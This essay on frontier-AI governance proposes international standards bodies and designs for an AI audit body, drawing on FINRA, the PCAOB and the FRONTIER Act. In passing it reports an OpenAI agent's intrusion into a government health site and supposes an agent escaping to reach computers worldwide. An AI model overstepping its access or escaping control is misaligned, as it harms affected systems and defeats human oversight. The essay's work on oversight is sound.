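On November 10, 2026, the Australian government announced a plan to regulate frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce the rules and the Australian AI Safety Institute would give technical advice. Developers would have to keep their models secure at every stage, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards.

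The government hasn't yet defined which companies the new law will cover, what evaluators will be able to see or what "quickly" means. It has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health site. One calls for exploring limits on how authorities can use what a company reports about an incident. Such limits encourage companies to report early, but if they are too broad, a company could report a serious breach and face no penalty. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement of the new law doesn't mention these limits.

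An international network of government AI institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't among them. The network later dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and now focuses on the science of measurement.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining what a test should measure before running it, recording every change to the method, and considering whether private questions would reduce the risk of contamination. It covers only automatically marked tests and leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests that depend on experts' judgment, and trials of whether a model helps people do something harmful. Those are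 the tests a government would most need to assess biological weapons risks, so the guide is more useful for dealing with leaked test questions.

### International standards, national enforcement

In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and the parties involved were too varied.

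Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford, has proposed something more modest. In an article published in Foreign Affairs on December 3, 2026, Trager (2026) calls for an international standards body that wouldn't inspect any company. It would work like this:

1. Governments create the body through a summit declaration, without waiting for a treaty.
2. Members agree on safety standards, such as compulsory outside evaluations and strict oversight of AI that develops its own successors.
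3. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
4. The body assesses whether countries have done this, certifies those that have and names those that haven't.
5. Members trade AI technology only with countries that meet the standards.

This proposal is modelled on the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The task force assesses countries' laws and regulators rather than inspecting banks itself, and it puts countries that fail on a grey list or a blacklist. Banks often stop doing business with blacklisted countries, because mishandling one risky client can cost them billions. Since the Group of Seven created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration, it has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to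 its standards.

Aviation shows how national enforcement works. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' safety oversight against international standards. If a country fails, its airlines can't start new services to the United States, which gives them a strong reason to press their own government for better inspectors.

Members could refuse to import AI services from badly regulated countries or to export what AI developers there need. Trager's examples of such exports include Dutch lithography machines, German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese materials for making chips. An earlier version by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested that a country might have to apply both import and export restrictions to earn its own certificate. That rule would discourage second-order free-riding, because a member that kept trading with an uncertified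 country would risk its own certificate.

The plan fits the procedure for assigning tasks to levels fairly well. It sets standards across the area where the harm could spread and leaves punishment to governments with the legal power to impose it. Trager also thinks members could set up the body within months and that it could collect data from companies that rent out computing power.

He is probably too optimistic about how easily the body could check compliance. Anyone can read a country's laws, so the body wouldn't need inspectors in California to find out whether American law requires incident reports. But a country could require outside evaluations and then accept a single lenient evaluator. The money-laundering task force dealt with this problem by rating how well laws work as well as what they require, and its assessors travel to each country they assess to question officials. An AI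 body would need to do the same, and its assessors would have to read at least some of the evaluations.

The penalty would also be hardest to use against the United States and China, where it matters most because the leading AI developers are there. In 2025 the task force's blacklist named only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and its grey list has included middle-sized economies such as Turkey and South Africa. A country that refused to buy American AI would hurt its own businesses, and a country that refused to sell chip-making equipment might face retaliation. Trager expects both the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. The suppliers have leverage if they act together, but each would prefer the others to stop selling first.

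### The case against many centres

Critics have good reason to object that dividing the work leaves gaps, duplicates tests, lets companies look for the most lenient authority, and makes it easy for everyone to blame somebody else.

Some gaps are deliberate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes, and that similar exceptions recur in the other frameworks it examined. The rules for military AI are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they exist. Other gaps come from thresholds, such as New York's revenue test, which, like a levy on revenue, doesn't cover a start-up that has nothing to sell yet.

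Repeated testing wastes the time of scarce experts. Suppose six developers each release three major models a year, and five governments each want six experts to spend four weeks testing every model. That makes 90 tests and 2,160 weeks of expert work, enough to keep about 45 people busy all year. If one government tested each model and the other four accepted the result, nine people could do the work.

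The natural response is mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's tests. It requires the authorities to agree on how to test and how much to disclose. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* says that governments, companies and researchers increasingly use their own methods, which makes their results hard to compare. It proposes a federated network of institutes with common standards for reporting incidents. The international network's guide would help a little, since it recommends that evaluators score every model by the same criteria, while allowing them to adapt prompts to bring out what each model can do.

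But relying fully on one tester is dangerous. When the American aviation agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX, authorities around the world accepted much of its work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. After the second crash, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft before the Americans did. Mutual recognition had spread one agency's mistake to many countries, and the other agencies limited the damage by acting independently. In the AI example, repeating a third of the 18 tests would need only three more people, and a lead tester would know that somebody might check its work.

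How easily a company can choose the most lenient authority depends on how the law is written. If rules apply only where a developer has its headquarters, the developer can move. New York's rules are harder to avoid because a developer would have to give up customers there. A company can still release a model first in a country with few requirements, or choose whichever evaluator asks for the least access. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised? (2020)* argues that a well-designed central body could discourage this, but warns that a central body may be slow and brittle, and that getting stuck with a badly designed one could be worse than having many bodies. Because AI is changing so fast, these risks seem a strong reason to centralise only standards and the exchange of warnings for now.

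Blame is harder to deal with when several authorities share the work, because each can rely on the others to keep watch. Suppose three authorities watch the same developer, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing a breach. Together they would notice 87.5% of breaches. If each relies on the other two and makes less effort, so that its own chance falls to 20%, together they would notice only about 49%, slightly less than the 50% that one authority doing its job would notice alone.

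Naming a lead body for each task would help by making clear who is responsible if it goes wrong. Within the EU, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so 27 national regulators don't each open their own case. California's law similarly lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the state's emergency office decides the federal rule is at least as strict. Between countries, the country where the developer trains its models is the natural lead, since it has the legal authority to enter the site.

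That government may also be the most reluctant to act, because the developer pays it taxes and may supply its army. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that governance below the national level isn't enough when the rewards for harmful actions outweigh the social penalties. National governance can fail for the same reason when one government is racing against another.

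So another authority needs the power to step in when the lead body does nothing. The rules could give the lead 14 days to respond to a serious warning, after which any other member could investigate and suspend the model in its own market. Aviation regulators have a similar power to ground aircraft in their own airspace, which removes most of the danger to the people below. Suspending a model protects a country less, because the developer can keep using it at home, and an agent that escapes there can still reach computers in every country that banned it.

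## Setting up the audit body

The six signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors, but no US national body yet decides who is qualified to do audits, assigns auditors to companies or checks the accuracy of audit reports. An audit body could do all or some of these jobs. The main models under discussion are a self-regulatory organisation funded by developers, private verifiers that compete under government licences, and independent audits in which the auditors state how much confidence their work justifies.

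### A self-regulator like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body to vet the most capable models before release. He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that developers would pay for the body and that it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

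FINRA is a private nonprofit organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Its board must have more members from outside the industry than from inside it. Member firms elect seven of the industry members, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. FINRA gets most of its money from fees that the firms pay. It also collects fines, but its policy is to ignore them when it sets its employees' pay, so that inspectors don't earn more by imposing fines.

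Much of FINRA's power depends on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator that supervises it. American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it can inspect FINRA and remove its officers. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the decision.

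On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the one Hassabis had proposed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

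The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, explain how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and decide who is qualified to audit them. 李 (2026) lists these functions in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* and adds that the working group hadn't decided whether the authority would also test models itself. Stan notes that the companies had not set out its enforcement powers.

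The working group didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with those companies, but his objection has merit because the authority would define which models need assessment and could therefore burden companies that had no say in its rules.

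Without backing from a regulator like the SEC, the AI authority would be much weaker than FINRA. Meta could decline to join, and a member could leave after an embarrassing finding, whereas a broker can't escape FINRA by resigning. Nobody outside the industry would have to approve the authority's rules or hear appeals against its decisions. One departure would also hurt it far more than it would hurt FINRA, because if three companies shared the costs equally, any of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving.

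Antitrust law is another problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix commission rates because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* raises the possibility that the Accord's regular meetings could give the companies some protection, but the Accord doesn't assign a regulator to approve what they agree there.

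Government supervision doesn't guarantee good enforcement either. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received several warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before it collapsed. The SEC had received warnings too.

### Private verifiers under licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving it, and each AI company would have to hire one. The government would license these regulators and could withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients missed the target.

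Fathom has promoted model legislation in American states under which a state would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and companies could choose whether to use them. If someone sued a verified company, the court would presume the company had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also means they would benefit from lenient verification, which would make it harder for people harmed by their models to win in court.

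California has enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a state report from November, on which Hadfield and other experts advised, that recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

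The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create licensed IVOs nationally and stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers. Developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development would each have to hire an IVO, which would report at least every six months. The IVO would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November.

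The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom (2026) argues that such a system can keep pace with the science because the law sets one public standard and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. This is an advantage over writing specific tests into a statute, because any fixed test will soon be out of date.

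Licensing works best when failures show up quickly. A government can count car accidents every month, but a safeguard against biological weapons could be useless for years without anybody noticing. Suppose an IVO keeps a client worth $4 million a year by being lenient, would lose $40 million if it lost its licence, and has a 2% chance each year of being caught. Leniency then costs it an average of only $0.8 million a year, much less than the $4 million it gains.

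The bill's standard also leaves a lot to judgment. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO might have to weigh new medicines against a small chance of a pandemic. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree, and the developer could hire the one whose judgment it preferred. The bill also protects an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Under the compulsory insurance proposal, by contrast, a monitor could lose a lot of money by overlooking a danger.

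Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled a market of private regulators in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warn against rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, because companies would adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking, leaving the regulators little reason to develop better methods. The researchers recommend that governments reward regulators by default and withhold the reward from any that missed something they should have found. This would also pay for monitoring when most developers are complying, but the government would need a way to discover what the regulators had missed.

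### Audits with a stated level of confidence

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and many co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, and to say how much confidence each audit justifies. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems. It resembles the better outside testing that developers already allow, and the auditor has to take much of the developer's information on trust.
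- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more access and extends the audit from individual systems to how the company manages risk. The paper treats this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** involves longer and closer scrutiny, with much less reliance on what the developer tells the auditor.
- **AAL-4** means continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. It should be strong enough for governments to rely on when they check an international treaty, but some of the necessary techniques still need to be developed.

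Suppose that 10% of developers have a serious hidden fault. If an audit finds half of these faults and never raises a false alarm, a developer that passes still has about a 5% chance of having one. If the audit finds 90% of them, the chance falls to about 1%. Unless the audit body states what share of faults its audit finds, developers that passed either audit could advertise the same result.

On this scale, METR's work inside Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1 because it covers the company's practices. Most of OpenAI's narrower agreements are probably closer to that level. The levels don't require any developer to accept an audit, but a self-regulator or a licensing agency could adopt them.

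| | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | FRONTIER Act | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Bill in the House | Published proposal |
| Who examines developers | Outside testers and auditors; the authority itself may also test | Licensed IVOs | Any independent auditor with enough access |
| Who chooses the auditor | Not announced | The developer | The scale works with any method of choice |
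| Who pays | Mostly developers, under Hassabis's proposal | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written | The scale works with any source of money |
| What a bad finding triggers | Not announced | A written response; suspension if a catastrophe is imminent | Nothing automatic |
| Government supervision | None planned | Licences, repeat assessments and a yearly review of the market | Optional |
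| Main weakness | Developers can stay out or leave | Developers can look for a lenient IVO | Nobody has to be audited |

### What happened when public inspectors checked company auditors

Audits of American companies provide some of the best evidence on how to supervise auditors, because the supervisor changed in 2002. Until then, accounting firms reviewed one another. A large firm typically chose another firm to examine a sample of its work every three years. In about 25 years, none of the biggest firms failed such a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review shortly before Andersen collapsed over its work for Enron.

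Peer review still had some value. In *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005), Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost clients after critical ones, so clients evidently found the reviews informative. But the critical reviews concerned smaller firms. A large firm that criticised another had to expect to be reviewed itself one day.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect listed companies' auditors. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be or have been certified public accountants. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but keeps criticisms of a firm's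 general quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then.

Several studies suggest that public inspection improved audits:

- Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some worked in countries that refused to admit American inspectors. Auditors whom the inspectors could visit were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls.
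- Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after the inspections began. Investors apparently trusted the figures more.
- Daniel Aobdia, in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018), found that auditors put in more effort after inspectors had criticised an audit and less after a clean inspection.

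Nobody assigned these inspections at random, and Sarbanes-Oxley changed many other rules at the same time. Lamoreaux's comparison deals with this best, because all the foreign companies were subject to American listing rules, whether or not inspectors had access to their auditors. Gipper and colleagues measured investors' trust, which can rise even if the accounts are no more accurate.

Public inspection was less successful at informing clients. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman reported in *Auditing the auditors* (2010) that clients had responded to peer reviews when choosing an auditor but didn't seem to respond to the new inspection reports. They point out that the PCAOB gives no overall verdict on a firm and keeps its criticisms of quality controls private. An AI audit body could combine public inspectors with a published overall grade for each auditor.

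### Whether to audit or to accredit

An AI audit body must first choose whether to examine developers itself or accredit others to do so. Accrediting others takes fewer staff and lets several evaluators try different methods, so one method's weaknesses don't affect every audit. But an accreditor may end up checking mainly certificates and written procedures, which can be in order even when the evaluator is careless. Britain has started with the profession. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), the government launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, to build trust in AI.

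If the body did the audits itself, its own experts would see the evidence, and with only about six leading developers, it wouldn't need an enormous staff. But it would have to judge its own work, and it would have a reason to hide a danger it had missed. Experience with company audits favours letting private evaluators do most of the audits while the body licenses them and repeats parts of their work. Tests that need secret information about weapons should still go to a government institute.

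### Seats on the board

FINRA gives a minority of board seats to the industry, while the PCAOB's members have to work there full-time and can't earn money from an accounting firm. The PCAOB's stricter rule suits AI better because a few AI developers could easily agree on which findings they would prefer to suppress, whereas FINRA's industry members represent thousands of firms with differing interests.

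Voting rules matter as much as the number of seats. Suppose a board has nine members, three of them from developers. If publishing a finding takes five votes, the developers need two allies to block it, but if it takes six, they need only one. Requiring broad agreement before the board criticises a developer therefore gives the developers more power than their three seats suggest.

Developers know useful things, such as which logs exist and how long a test takes. They could advise the board through a committee, or hold two of its nine seats but not vote on individual cases. One of those two seats should go to a smaller company or a developer of open models, which would partly answer Gomez's complaint.

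Who appoints the outsiders also matters. 李 reports that the Standards Authority's working group had discussed Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, as possible scientific advisers, though it hadn't approached everyone on its list. Both know the field well, but Barnes would be advising the body that decides who may compete with METR, and Christiano has ties to a company the authority would oversee. They would need to give up those roles or stay out of decisions that affect them.

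A public authority could appoint the board instead, but a president might then use the board against a company he disliked. Staggered terms would reduce that risk. If each member of a nine-person board serves nine years and one seat opens each year, a president can normally replace only four members in a four-year term, one short of a majority.

### Who assigns the auditors and how long they stay

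The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own IVOs. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment was part of the reform that made auditors more truthful. An AI audit body could similarly choose at random from the licensed auditors with the right skills. The developer could object to an auditor because of a conflict of interest, but not because of the auditor's earlier findings.

Auditors could still compete under such a system. Suppose three auditors qualify for an audit, and the one with the most accurate record gets two tickets in the draw while the others get one each. That auditor would win half of the work on average instead of a third. Fathom's verifiers would still have a reason to improve their methods, but they would need to impress the audit body instead of the developers.

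A long assignment helps an auditor understand a developer but also gives the auditor time to become friends with its staff. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead partner to leave a company's audit after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds (2002) found that financial reports were lower in quality when the audit firm had been with a company for only two or three years than when it had been there for a medium length of time. They found no decline in longer relationships. New auditors probably miss things because they don't yet know the business.

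An auditor who needs six months to learn how an AI developer works would spend half of a one-year assignment learning, but only a tenth of a five-year one. A reasonable starting point might be to replace the lead auditor after three years and the whole organisation after five. Nobody has tested these periods in AI, and the body should adjust them if re-checks show that new auditors miss too much.

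The prospect of a job at a developer can also tempt evaluators to go easy on it. Sarbanes-Oxley bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. An AI audit body could similarly make evaluators wait a year before joining a developer they have examined, preferably with some pay. A much longer ban might deter people from becoming evaluators.

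The ban should also cover the body's own inspectors. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to check, and then revised some of its audit papers. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case over this and over cheating in training exams.

### From a finding to a correction

An auditor's finding needs to start a process with deadlines. The FRONTIER Act sets out the following one:

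1. The developer has 14 days after it receives the report to tell the IVO what it will do about each problem.
2. The IVO then has seven days to say whether these steps are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
4. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

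A developer that ignores its deadlines risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the bill sets no clear penalty for a developer that responds on time with a plan the IVO considers inadequate, unless a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. Congress could, for example, let the department order a specific correction after a second inadequate plan and apply the existing daily fine if the developer refused.

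The developer should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the finding. A fine can wait until the appeal is decided, but a dangerous model shouldn't stay in use for months during the appeal. Under the bill, a suspension takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within another 30 days. Since the Secretary also issued the suspension, the later review by a federal court matters more for independence.

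Appeals can also make a body more lenient over time. Developers appeal against harsh findings, but hardly anyone appeals against mild ones, so the appeals panel mostly corrects mistakes that hurt developers. To balance this, the rules could let a government institute or the original auditor ask the panel to reopen a case the body has closed. Auditors who lose their licences also need a right of appeal, because otherwise a body under the industry's influence could get rid of the strictest auditors.

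### How many audits to repeat

Suppose that 10% of the passes auditors award are wrong, and that a back-check always exposes a wrong one. The chance that n back-checks will expose at least one is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Passes re-checked | Chance of finding at least one wrong pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 29 | 95% |

A body therefore needs 29 back-checks for a 95% chance of finding a wrong pass. Six developers, each audited twice a year, produce only 12 results a year, and back-checking all of them gives a 72% chance. If the body followed Gujarat and back-checked a fifth, it would cover only two or three audits and would probably find no wrong passes.

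With so few developers, the body should re-check every audit. The remaining 28% is then the chance that all 12 passes were right, and no longer a risk of overlooking a wrong one. A clean year is still fairly weak evidence that the auditors are accurate. Even if they got 22% of passes wrong, all 12 back-checks would come out clean about one year in 20. The body would need about two and a half years to complete 29 back-checks.

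Back-checks will miss some mistakes too. If a back-check catches a wrong pass only 70% of the time, the chance of finding at least one wrong pass in a year falls from 72% to 58%, and the body needs 42 back-checks to reach 95%. The second examiner should therefore use different questions and read different logs from the first.

If a full back-check takes six experts four weeks, repeating all 12 audits would keep about six people busy all year. Companies of this size could afford that, but the experts would be hard to find. The body could save time by rerunning only the tests that decided each result, reading a new random sample of logs and interviewing a few employees again. It should keep its choice of tests and logs secret until the audit is finished, because auditors who know what inspectors will look at may alter that work beforehand, as happened at KPMG.

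A second examiner also needs good records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act allows oversight to begin too late because it lacks contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The bill does require developers and IVOs to keep each full report and its supporting materials for at least five years. That helps preserve the evidence the IVO collected, but logs that nobody requested may no longer exist when a second examiner needs them.

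Someone also has to check the audit body, as the SEC does for FINRA and the PCAOB. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order repeat assessments, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent and numerous enough. An industry body without a public supervisor could at least let a foreign government's institute repeat a few of its back-checks each year and publish the results without the industry body's approval.

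### Signs that an audit body is failing

An audit body can publish plenty of reports and still be failing. Outsiders can look for several warning signs, though each may have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse findings | Auditors avoid offending developers | Developers fixed their problems early | Back-checks by a different group |
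| Late reports | The developer is withholding records or arguing over the wording | A difficult investigation | The dates of requests, replies and drafts |
| Unexplained redactions | The developer is hiding bad results | Real secrets that are hard to describe safely | The full text, with an independent reader |
| Clients hire their auditors | Auditors soften reports in the hope of a job | Few other employers need their skills | Whether findings became milder before the move |

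A lack of adverse findings becomes more worrying with time. If each monthly audit has a 20% chance of uncovering a serious problem, the chance of finding none is about 7% over 12 audits and about 0.5% over 24. After two years without an adverse finding, either the developers are much safer than expected or the auditors aren't finding the problems.

The body should publish the data that would reveal these signs, including the number of findings at each level of severity, how late each report was, who requested each redaction and why, and which auditors left to work for developers. It should break the data down by developer and by auditor, because an industry-wide average could hide one company whose reports always arrive late and which hires its auditors' best people soon afterwards.
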